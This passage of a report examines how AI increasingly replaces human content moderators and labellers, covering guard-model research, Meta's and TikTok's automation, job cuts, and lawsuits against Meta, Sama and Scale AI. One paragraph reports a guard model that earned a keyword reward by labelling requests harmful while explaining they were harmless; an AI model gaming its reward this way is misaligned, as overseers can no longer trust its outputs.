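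A likely reason is that GPT-3's examples did not read like what users type. A user may mention self-harm near the end of a long message about exams, while a model asked for a text about self-harm tends to write about nothing else. Models write far better now, but OpenAI's June 2026 description of its moderation model still lists user data and expert labels alongside synthetic examples. This suggests the company still needs the first two, though it doesn't disclose how much each source contributes.

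The Korean telecoms company KT used models to write the answers in a safety dataset. In the cycle that *SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes, crowdworkers first wrote dangerous prompts from a taxonomy with 59 subcategories, and a model wrote at least two answers to each. Crowdworkers then scored each answer's safety from 0 to 4 by counting elements such as a refusal and a reason for refusing. Models wrote further answers aimed at particular scores, and crowdworkers corrected the answers that missed their target.

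The team retrained its models on the results and repeated the cycle three times, aiming to reduce the share people had to correct each time. The finished dataset has 17,278 prompts and 35,615 answers, and training on it raised three models' average scores on two safety tests by 7 to 11 points.

Han and colleagues had a model write most of the answers, but crowdworkers still had to think up prompts about violence and suicide, which is probably the worse half of the job. The researchers would have preferred experts for the prompts but found them too expensive. A model could write the prompts too, with people checking a sample, but this doesn't work for every kind of harm. Generating sexual images of children to train a filter, for example, would be a crime in many countries.

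### Labels assigned by a model

Most recent guard models already learn from labels that other models assigned. Models match human labels well on whether a text is harmful at all, as in the checks on Qwen's and ExpGuard's labels, but they do worse when the answer depends on a specific feature of the text. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separates three questions that moderation rules often mix together: whether the text contains offensive or explicit words, whether the author means harm, and whether the text gives details that someone could use to cause harm.

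An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into a label for each question. On the author's intention, a text is unsafe if

$$f_2>3,\qquad f_3>3\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_3-f_6>2$$

Here $f_2$ measures how much the text concerns a harmful topic, $f_3$ how strongly the author approves of or urges the harm, and $f_6$ how neutral the author is. A comment that urges people to burn down a mosque might score 9, 8 and 0 and be classed as unsafe, while a news report that quotes the comment might score 9, 1 and 9 and be classed as safe.

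On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, GPT-4.1's labels matched the original human labels 86% of the time for offensive words, 75% for intention and 70% for usable detail. Not every mismatch is a mistake by GPT-4.1, because the people who labelled the dataset were answering a broader question.

Zhang and colleagues then tested other models on the same questions. In a sample of 5,000 messages from real chatbot conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99% of the texts that the original labels marked as unsafe. When asked only about harmful intention, it flagged 16% of the texts that the formula counted as unsafe, and when asked about usable detail, it flagged 29%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 73% and 65%, respectively. Models also flagged too many jokes and quotations when asked only about offensive words.

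GPT-4.1 supplied the scores, so some of these misses may be its false alarms, although people who checked a sample largely agreed with its labels. Newer models may also do better. But a company that tested Gemini only on the combined question would have thought it nearly perfect. The distinctions matter because severity levels, such as those in OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, depend on them.

### Classifiers that read the policy

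Most classifiers store their rules in their parameters. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but refuse to diagnose. With an ordinary classifier, the company would have to label new examples and retrain it. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the rule as text along with the item to judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, works this way and writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

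CourtGuard splits the policy documents into passages and retrieves the ones most similar to the text in question. A language model is then prompted to argue both that the text is dangerous and breaks the policy, and the opposite, for two rounds. The same model then acts as judge and scores the breach of policy and the practical danger from 1 to 3 each. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. A vague remark about picking locks might get 2 + 1 (safe), and a working recipe for poison 3 + 3 (unsafe).

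To test a rule change, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced CourtGuard's safety policy with rules against vandalism on Wikipedia. Without retraining, CourtGuard judged 90 of 100 edits correctly. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be between about 83% and 95%. Half of the edits were vandalism, probably a much higher share than in a real queue.

They also compared CourtGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, a conventional guard model with fixed rules. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the reference labels.

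| Test | Items | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | CourtGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's own test set | 450 | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Questions that sound dangerous, many of them harmless | 180 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 180 | 57% | 75% | 80% |
| Real chatbot conversations | 270 | 66% | 72% | 66% |
| Average of all eight tests | 1,820 | 82% | 87% | 86% |

The policy readers had no clear advantage on familiar harms. All three systems did badly on the real conversations. This may be partly because the labels cover toxicity and attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, while CourtGuard judges whether an answer breaks a policy.

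Giving a model the policy to read helps more when the rules are new. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model of the same name from the bank Capital One. The researchers kept 20 categories out of training, then tested several guard models on policies for those categories. WildGuard had an F1 score of 78, gpt-oss-safeguard 87 and AdaGuard 88. Google's Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with no special training for this task, scored 89.

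Models that reason before labelling are slower than those that don't. On the same hardware, WildGuard took 1.4 seconds per item and gpt-oss-safeguard took 8 seconds with its shortest reasoning. With its longest reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard took 63 seconds, and its F1 on the new policies fell to 78. Equidem's interviewees also had about eight seconds for each case, though a company can run many copies of a model at once. AdaGuard saves time by reasoning only about cases that it predicts will be hard.

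On HarmBench, a set of attacks on chatbots, OpenAI's model had an F1 of 82 in Suleymanov and colleagues' test and 96 to 100 in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test. The first team tested it on chatbots' answers and the second on users' requests. A company therefore can't assume that a paper's error rate applies to its own product. It needs test items from its own traffic, and people to label them.

Replacing labellers with a model also requires a policy that the model can follow. A labeller who meets an unclear rule can ask about it, as one Sama labeller did, but a model will usually label the item anyway. The people who compare the model's labels with their own judgement are the ones likely to notice that the rule was ambiguous.

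### When models check models

If one model labels the data and another checks the labels, mistakes that both make go unnoticed. Suppose two models label the same 1,000 items as harmful or harmless, each gets 100 wrong, and people review the items on which they disagree. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 items, and they will disagree on about 180. If they learned from similar data and share 60 mistakes, they will disagree on only 80. Agreement rises from about 82% to 92% and people have less to review, but the number of wrong labels that nobody checks rises from about 10 to 60.

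*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* describes how other models helped train and test a guard model. The labels came from more than 55 public datasets with over 208,000 items in all. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an explanation for each label, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini discarded explanations that didn't fit. In the last stage of training, a model judged the guard's answers and rewarded the correct ones. A model also graded the finished guard.

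The team had good reason to use a model as judge, because an earlier reward counted matching keywords and the guard model could earn it by labelling a request harmful while explaining why it was harmless. But the two people who checked the dataset saw at most one item in 800.

AdaGuard's results have a similar weakness. Models wrote the policy descriptions, reasoning and reference verdicts for its test on new policies, though people checked the quality of the verdicts. AdaGuard's score of 88 therefore mostly measures agreement with other models.

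Meta plans to use AI to measure how much rule-breaking material remains on its networks, as well as to remove it, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It estimates the amount that remains by labelling samples of content. In late 2025 its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If changes to human review can raise the estimate by about half, replacing the reviewers with a model could also change it a lot. If the removal model and the measurement model both missed a post, it would stay online and go uncounted.

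People therefore have to label some items without a model's help, including items on which the models agree. This reference set can be much smaller than a training set. To measure a recall of about 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a company needs

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times0.9\times0.1}{0.03^2}\approx384$$

items that people have confirmed as harmful. For 13 categories, the number in OpenAI's moderation model, that comes to about 5,000 items. In 80 languages it would come to about 400,000, and the company would have to find people who speak each of them. In practice, companies will probably accept much less certainty for small languages.

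The set also goes out of date. A policy can't list a code word for drugs that nobody at the company has heard of, and two models that don't recognise the word will both label the message harmless. User reports and reviewers who speak the local slang can reveal the missed word. Fewer people can notice it in a chatbot conversation, because no other user sees the exchange.

The items that companies send to people because models disagree about them are harder to classify but not necessarily more disturbing. A sarcastic threat, for example, is harder to classify than a beheading video. Adding a random sample of items on which the models agree would reveal some of the mistakes they share, and most of that sample would be harmless and easier on reviewers.

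### What Meta's tests show

The most detailed claims about replacing reviewers come from social media companies. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. These vendors have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta expects the new systems to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which are likely to harm the people who do them, and to handle areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

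According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and decide the most serious cases, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Before it deploys a model, Meta compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and it requires the model to do consistently better than current methods.

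In early tests, Meta's AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The average gain seems to be much smaller, and the example Meta published was probably one of its best. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, from heise online, cites a Financial Times report that language models made 13% fewer errors than reviewers in internal tests and found 10% more violations.

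Meta reports that its systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that they previously covered about 80 languages. This could be a large improvement for users whose language had no moderators. But Meta's announcement includes no error rates by language, so outsiders can't tell whether the systems work as well in Amharic as in English.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that users produced in a quarter. That could still be a large number of mistakes, because users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The figure doesn't measure what share of removals were mistakes.

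Automated mistakes can also spread faster than human ones. A faulty update can cause errors on the same kind of post everywhere until someone notices, whereas a tired reviewer's errors affect only some of the posts in one queue. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

### The jobs

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). AI already did half of Meta's content review, according to Axios, as cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

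Despite Hutchinson's headline, a 90% cut in workload, if measured by the number of posts reviewed, doesn't necessarily mean a 90% cut in staff. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 posts, of which 900 take 10 seconds each and 100 take three minutes each. The easy posts take 2.5 hours in total and the hard ones take 5. A model that handles all the easy posts would do 90% of the reviews but save only a third of the reviewers' time.

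Several companies have already cut thousands of jobs:

| Employer and place | Date | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Netherlands | 2025 | 300 |
| TikTok, Germany | 2025 | 150 |
| TikTok, London | August 2025 | 300 |
| Telus, Barcelona (moderating for Meta) | 2025 | 2,062 |
| TikTok, Ireland | Announced July 2026 | 667 |

The TikTok figures come from Israel (2026), *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, and the Telus figure comes from *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026). AI may not have replaced everyone in the table. Telus attributed the Barcelona layoffs to the end of its contract with Meta, and Sama also cut jobs in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract. Israel's article reports that the platforms are moving some of the work to cheaper countries and calls AI a pretext for the cuts. In the UK, Elton (2026), *TikTok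 is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, links the cuts to a shift towards AI-first moderation, which dismissed workers are contesting.

The 667 jobs at risk in Ireland make up 40% of TikTok's staff there and are mainly in the department that moderates content for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. The Irish tech workers' union Data-CWU says the people affected include those who write the rules, experts in local languages, and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism. These are much the same jobs that Meta says people should keep. If the union is right, TikTok may be cutting the staff it would need to tell whether its AI works.

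Moderators in Barcelona complain about their part in training AI. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) describes people who believed they were tracking fake news and spent years, in secret, watching the worst of social media. According to the article, the companies sacrificed the moderators' mental health to train AI. infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) adds that nobody told them what the work was for.

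Their complaint is technically plausible, because a company can use stored moderation decisions to train a new model, or at least to test one. But this doesn't prove that the Barcelona decisions trained the models that now do the work. Meta and TikTok could settle the question by disclosing where their training labels came from.

If companies used workers' moderation decisions to train models that would replace them, the workers got hourly wages while the companies got labels they could reuse for years. Workers who know they are training a replacement might ask for higher pay or a longer contract, but they can't if their employer hides the purpose.

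### Who gains and who loses

Automation protects people from future exposure. Surveys find more distress among moderators than among students, and if the job causes all of the difference, it harms about 8 to 16 of every 100 moderators. If the company replaces everyone, the other 84 or more lose their income, and their health may not improve. The comparison is rough because the surveys miss people who had already left, and a case of PTSD can be much worse than losing a job. But it helps explain why many workers want their jobs made safer rather than eliminated.

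Workers who are already ill won't recover just because a model takes over their work. They may also lose any counselling their employer provided at the same time as their income.

Reviewers who keep their jobs could find the work easier or worse, depending on which cases models handle. They would see less graphic material if models took it and left them with satire and appeals, but a few people would see little else if models settled the easy cases and passed on the most serious ones. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's services sent NCMEC more than 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children. If people read every report, at 50 per person per shift, the work would occupy about 200 of them full time for the whole quarter.

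Replacing a rushed moderator with a more accurate model helps both the person who posts and the people who might see the post. If the model is worse, the company saves money while users see more abuse or lose legitimate posts, and moderators lose their jobs. Meta's average gain of 13% suggests that its models are somewhat better than its reviewers overall, but they may still be worse in some languages or for some types of abuse. A company could limit replacement to areas where an independent test shows that the model does better.

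According to heise online, people familiar with Meta's plans say the change will save billions of dollars and is mainly meant to help pay for the company's investment in AI. Meta denies that this is the motive. If the savings are that large, Meta could easily afford to help the people it no longer needs. A year's pay for all 2,062 Barcelona moderators would cost about €62 million, assuming €30,000 each.

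## Lawsuits, regulation and worker organising

Meta could end the Barcelona contract without dismissing any moderators, because Telus employed them. The same arrangement helps a client defend itself when workers fall ill. People normally bring claims over pay, dismissal or injury against their employer, and the client can argue that it never employed them, even if it wrote the rules they applied and chose the material they saw.

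Lawyers have made two arguments for holding client companies liable to workers employed by contractors. The first is that the client was really the employer. The second is that a client that controls the work must take care not to injure the people who do it, whoever employs them. Workers in Kenya have relied mainly on the first argument, and Americans who moderated for Facebook used the second.

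### The Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama

The Kenyan lawsuits concern social media moderation, not chatbots. Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama had brought to Nairobi to moderate Facebook, filed the first in May 2022 on behalf of himself and other moderators. According to Nothias, a researcher at New York University, he alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. Sama had dismissed him in 2019 after he led an attempt to form a union. Vota cites TIME's report that the dismissal letter accused him of putting the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

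The second case followed Sama's decision in January 2023 to stop moderating content. Forty-three moderators sued that March, and the group later grew to about 185. They called the redundancies a sham and retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, and alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. They also asked the court to cancel their non-disclosure agreements.

On 2 June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court sided with the moderators in a preliminary ruling. According to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*, he found that Meta "owned the job" and was their principal employer, while Sama was merely its agent and manager. Nothias writes that one reason was the moderators' use of Facebook's own software.

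The ruling came with temporary orders, set out in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). Until the trial, Meta and Sama could not dismiss the moderators or worsen their terms, and had to extend any contract about to run out. Meta could not give the work to Majorel's recruits unless it kept the existing moderators on. The judge also ordered Meta and Sama to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care, and to protect foreign moderators from deportation.

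All three companies appealed. Meta argued that it had no contract with the moderators and so could not change their terms, and that only the immigration department could issue work permits. Sama said it was Meta's service provider and that the judge had in effect reinstated people before hearing the case. Its lawyer also argued that the moderators had produced only one medical report, about insomnia; the Kenyatta National Hospital diagnoses were not yet public. Majorel complained that it had leased offices and trained staff for work it was now barred from doing, and that the orders stopped it from serving 25 other countries.

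Despite the orders, the moderators had gone unpaid for four months by the time mediation began in August 2023, according to *Back to court* (2023) by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports their case. Willy Mutunga, Kenya's former chief justice, was due to lead the talks, which had a 21-day limit. The talks collapsed in October, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of repeatedly asking for more time and then refusing to take responsibility. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

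### What the appeal court changed

In two decisions on 20 September 2024, the Court of Appeal held that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, so both cases could go to trial. It also set aside Ongaya's orders because he had decided final questions at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The finding that Meta was the moderators' true employer is therefore no longer binding, though a trial judge could reach the same conclusion after hearing evidence.

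The jurisdiction decision still matters to other foreign companies. Meta had argued that it was an American company with an Irish subsidiary and no physical or virtual presence in Kenya. According to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Mutemi replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned revenue from them and paid Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian judgment against Valve, an American video game company that did business in Australia through its online customers. An AI company that sells chatbot subscriptions in Kenya without an office there could face the same argument.

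In February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in both cases, delaying the trial again, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026). Thirty former moderators also filed a new claim for 3.6 billion shillings in 2026. One of them, codenamed MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not comply, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Four and a half years after Motaung sued, Kenya's courts have not settled whether Meta was an employer.

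| Case | Who is suing | What they want | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung, 2022 | One moderator, for himself and others | Declarations that Meta and Sama violated their rights, and other remedies | Can proceed to trial |
| Redundancies, 2023 | About 185 moderators | Reinstatement, damages and cancelled NDAs | Can proceed to trial; 2023 orders set aside |
| New claim, 2026 | 30 former moderators | 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) | Recently filed |

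### How much money is at stake

Newsday and ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* both report that the 185 moderators want $1.6 billion, which would be about $8.6 million each. But Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they were asking for one million shillings each (roughly $7,700), which comes to about $1.4 million in total.

The larger figure probably belongs to a third lawsuit against Meta in Kenya, in which two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group accuse Facebook of spreading content that fuelled ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Nothias writes that they want a fund of 1.6 billion for victims. The moderators may also be claiming more than the lawyer mentioned, because their petition lists several kinds of damages, but a total a thousand times higher would be surprising.

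One million shillings is about 17 months' pay for a Sama moderator, who earned 60,000 shillings a month including an allowance. The 30 new claimants want 120 million each, or about 167 years of that pay. A company that buys labelling could build one million shillings into its prices, but few companies would buy moderation in Kenya if courts regularly awarded 120 million.

### The end of Sama

Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Meta, a Sama client since 2017, ended a major contract in 2026. Sama tried to keep the work but failed, and on 16 April it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people, most of whom worked on that contract, according to the report. Meta said it had stopped working with Sama because Sama did not meet its standards.

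Sama issued the notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which requires a month's notice and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. Someone who had worked two years on Sama's lowest salary would get about 31,000 shillings in severance, or one month's pay. The company also promised counselling and help with the transition.

In April, Sama said it would continue data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Less than seven months later it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). Sama blamed the lawsuits. Legal costs may well have hurt it, and the court cases may have put off clients. But Sama survived four years of litigation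 and only a few months without Meta's contract, so losing the contract probably mattered at least as much.

Liquidation doesn't end the moderators' claims, but those who win can expect to collect much less from Sama. A liquidator sells what the company owns and divides the money among its creditors in a fixed order. Under Kenya's Insolvency Act, employees are among the first to be paid for recent wages and redundancy pay, but only up to 200,000 shillings each. Damages for trauma or unfair dismissal rank with ordinary unpaid bills. If ordinary claims came to $20 million and Sama had $2 million left for them, a moderator awarded one million shillings in damages would get 100,000.

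It also matters which Sama company is in liquidation. The moderators sued Samasource Kenya EPZ, the Kenyan subsidiary of a San Francisco company. If the subsidiary has few assets of its own, its former staff could win and still collect almost nothing.

They may also wait for years. Banda Homes, a Kenyan property firm, has been in insolvency proceedings since 2021, and its liquidator called another creditors' meeting for November 2026. The notice did not include the amount available to creditors, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

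Meta, by contrast, can pay any plausible award. If a trial judge finds that it was the moderators' employer, Sama's collapse will barely affect what they recover. If not, they may recover only a share of Sama's remaining assets. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, which works on accountability in Africa's technology sector, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). The Lab argues that workers now have to pursue claims against a contractor and cannot hold the company that benefits from their labour to account.

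### What a ruling would mean for AI labelling

Computer Weekly's *Kenyan workers win High Court appeal to take Meta to trial* describes the claimants as moderators and data labellers, but in the court's orders they are all Facebook content moderators. A ruling in their favour would still worry AI companies. Foxglove argued in 2023 that if Facebook, TikTok or OpenAI were the "true employer" of their moderators, these companies could no longer hide behind intermediaries such as Sama.

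Whether OpenAI would count as an employer depends on the legal test. Under Ongaya's view that the question is who owned the work, OpenAI looks much like Meta, because it chose the categories and used the labels in its own product. OpenAI has a better defence if the test is who managed people from day to day, because Sama set the wages and the workload. Meta's control was easier to see because its moderators worked in Meta's software.

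The people who labelled text for OpenAI may also be too late to sue. Kenya's Employment Act generally gives workers three years to bring a claim, and that project ended in March 2022. They could try a constitutional petition, as Motaung did, but would have to explain the delay.

Workers on gig platforms would find the Kenyan argument harder to use, because they often don't know which client to sue. The platform is the more obvious defendant, and several American lawsuits are against platforms.

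### Lawsuits in the United States

The largest payment to moderators so far came from a lawsuit against Facebook that was settled without a ruling on who employed them. Americans who had moderated Facebook through outsourcing firms argued that the company was negligent because it controlled how they worked and gave them unsafe tools. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 people, an average of about $4,600 each before lawyers' fees, without admitting wrongdoing. Everyone was to get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could get more. Facebook also agreed to changes such as muting videos by default.

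The negligence argument fits AI labelling quite well, because a client that writes the taxonomy, supplies the labelling software and decides whether it has a blur setting controls much of what could injure a labeller. But a settlement sets no precedent, so the next group of workers would have to make the argument again.

Former contractors filed three lawsuits against Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025. Two concern pay and misclassification, which means treating people as independent contractors when the law would count them as employees. The third concerns psychological harm and includes the allegations about chatbot conversations on murder and suicide. Scale AI replied that it warns workers and lets them stop, which mostly addresses the third lawsuit.

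To classify a worker as an independent contractor in California, a company has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second condition looks hard for Scale AI to meet, because labelling data is its business. Scale AI can argue that its workers choose their own hours and often work for several platforms, but it has to meet all three conditions.

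Workers who won classification as employees would get a minimum wage, overtime and paid waiting time, which many of the US workers surveyed in 2025 lacked. They could also claim workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme for employees, if they were injured. But many companies' terms require individual arbitration, a private procedure that can prevent workers from suing as a group. A worker who is owed $300 for unpaid training has little reason to pursue the claim alone. The US Department of Labor investigated whether Scale AI was following federal wage law, but dropped the investigation in 2025.

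A union has tried to make a client bargain as an employer. In 2023, people who worked on YouTube Music through the contractor Cognizant voted to join the Alphabet Workers Union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, ruled that Google was their joint employer and ordered it to negotiate with them. Google refused and went to court. Meanwhile, Cognizant's contract ended and the workers lost their jobs, so an appeals court threw out the order in 2025 because there was no longer anything to decide. These workers were not moderators, but they faced the same problem as Sama's staff, which is that a client can end a contract in weeks while a court may take years to decide who the employer is.

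### Complaints and new rules in Europe

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Scale AI's platform Outlier on behalf of workers in Europe. According to an analysis that ChatGPT wrote and Hetzscholdt (2026) published as *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, the workers accuse Scale AI of tracking them through third-party software, checking their identity with facial scans, and failing to answer requests for their data. The complaints cover France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Reuters reported that Scale AI had not immediately commented.

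The unanswered requests are probably the easiest part to prove, because a regulator can check the e-mails. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to reply, with up to two more for complicated requests, and the workers say they waited for months. They asked, among other things, whether software was making decisions about them. That information could help someone challenge a suspension, which on Outlier may come with no clear reason.

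The tracking claims rest partly on recordings of what workers' browsers sent to other companies. These can show that a browser contacted an advertising firm, but not whether the worker had agreed to it or what the firm did with the data. Regulators would need Scale AI's own records for that. Outlier acknowledges in its privacy policy that it may measure people's faces when they sign up and again later, and keep the data for up to two years after their last interaction. Identity checks have a legitimate purpose because people sell and share accounts. The dispute is about whether Outlier needs this much data and whether workers can really refuse.

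A research report published with the complaints draws on about 35 interviews in 13 countries and 94 instruction manuals for labellers. Like the US survey, it describes unstable access to tasks, unpaid preparation and psychological strain. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but Europe's data-protection authorities don't need to know that to decide five individual complaints. If they side with the workers, they can order Scale AI to change its practices and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The fine would go to the state, and workers seeking compensation would have to go to court.

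EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. When the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must explain it in writing. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state. They must assess psychological as well as physical risks and give workers a private way to contact each other. People who label disturbing material alone at home currently lack such a channel.

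The directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery. It applies to any platform whose workers are in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it covers an Outlier worker in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi. People who label data for an ordinary outsourcing firm usually have an employment contract already, so the presumption of employment adds nothing for them. Until a member state passes a law implementing the directive, workers there generally can't use it against a private company.

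Since 2017, French law has required very large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers, in France and abroad. People harmed by a company's failure to do so can sue in France. The law could matter to Teleperformance's moderators in Kenya because the company has its headquarters in Paris. It does not cover American clients without a large French business.

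The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, agreed in June 2025 to write a binding convention on platform work, including work done entirely online. It scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and workers usually benefit only once their own government changes national law. The convention is aimed at platforms, so it would do less for workers like Sama's employees, whose problem was with their employer's client.

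### Where the law recognises psychological injury

Even a worker with an undisputed employer may struggle to get compensation for PTSD. Many compensation laws were written for injuries such as broken bones, and a mental illness can have causes outside work. The ILO added PTSD to its list of occupational diseases in 2010, but countries don't have to follow the list.

California's workers' compensation law covers psychiatric injury if work was the main cause, which normally means more than half of it. The worker must also have worked for the employer for at least six months, unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused the injury. Someone hired only for a project of about five months, the length of Sama's work for OpenAI, would not qualify. Some other US states compensate a mental injury only if a physical one caused it.

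In January 2024 a court in Barcelona, Spain, ruled that the mental illness of a man who had moderated content for Meta through a contractor was a work accident. That classification makes it harder for an employer to blame the illness on the worker's private life, and it generally brings better sick pay. The ruling concerned only one man, so other moderators would still have to prove their own cases.

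Kenyan moderators are asking for psychiatric care while their case goes on, which most compensation schemes don't provide. Ongaya granted it, but the Court of Appeal set that order aside along with his others. He had also told Kenyan authorities to review how well the law protects digital workers. If the government acted on this, labellers could benefit without suing.

### What workers' organisations want and have won

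Most of the groups that represent data workers are new. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked for contractors of Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Mathenge, who had worked on Sama's project for OpenAI, made the documentary *Data Workers Organizing* about how conditions at Sama led to the union. He released it through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which data workers study and describe their own workplaces. The project lets workers publish evidence without relying on a journalist or a leaked document.

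Kenya's Data Labelers Association represents workers on gig platforms and at outsourcing firms, and Koebler says it is fighting low pay. The global alliance of moderators' unions, launched in Nairobi in April 2025, is seeking the same protections in every country so that clients can't avoid them by moving the work.

A vote to form a union doesn't oblige an employer to negotiate. In Kenya, an employer has to recognise a registered union once a simple majority of eligible staff belong to it. A majority is difficult to reach when contracts last only a few months, and harder still on a platform, where nobody knows how many colleagues they have. Sama, the union's best-known opponent, has also closed.

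The Alphabet Workers Union has more members in secure jobs and has concentrated on pay. It campaigned for Google's search raters at the contractor RaterLabs, some of whom earned as little as $10 an hour. At the start of 2023 they got a raise to about $14. The union credits its campaign, and the timing supports this, although a tight labour market was also pushing up low wages across the United States. At GlobalLogic, more than 200 people who rated Google's AI lost their jobs in September 2025 during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some filed complaints that the company had retaliated against them for organising.

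Workers have won most of their gains through publicity and the law rather than collective agreements. They won the right to sue Meta in Kenya, and Kenya's data protection commissioner opened an investigation after workers described the smart glasses footage. On paper, workers at Sama gained paid overtime and longer contracts after talking to Fairwork's researchers. These gains are fragile because none of them required clients to keep buying the work. Many Sama employees spoke up in 2023 to ask for better jobs, but their jobs no longer existed three years later.

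### Does liability drive the work away?

Outsourcing firms and some governments argue that lawsuits such as Kenya's mainly hurt the workers, because clients will move contracts to countries where nobody sues. Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* points out that Sama stopped doing moderation after Cognizant did, and that nobody has a good answer to workers' suffering. Kenya's government has taken the argument seriously. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2024 proposed making outsourcing firms, and not their clients, answerable for employment claims. Future moderators could then no longer make the Kenyan moderators' main argument, that the client is answerable.

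Sama says lawsuits ruined it, and over a thousand Kenyans lost their jobs the same year. A company choosing between two cities with similar wages would probably avoid the one where a judge had called its competitor a "principal employer".

But the evidence that liability caused these moves is weak. When Sama stopped moderating in 2023, Meta gave the work to Majorel in the same city, where the same courts could hear the same claims. In April 2026 Meta ended the labelling contract a few weeks after the footage scandal, and blamed Sama's standards. TikTok has cut moderators in Germany and the Netherlands, where no comparable lawsuit had succeeded, and the savings from cheaper labour and AI are enough to explain the cuts. Moving the work doesn't always prevent legal claims. In 2025 lawyers were preparing claims over psychological harm that moderators for Meta said they had suffered at a Majorel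 site in Ghana.

The argument also assumes that only the workers' country can hold a client responsible. If clients were liable at home for conditions at every supplier, as large French companies partly are, they would gain much less by leaving Nairobi for Accra. They could still save on wages by moving to a cheaper country, but they would no longer escape liability.
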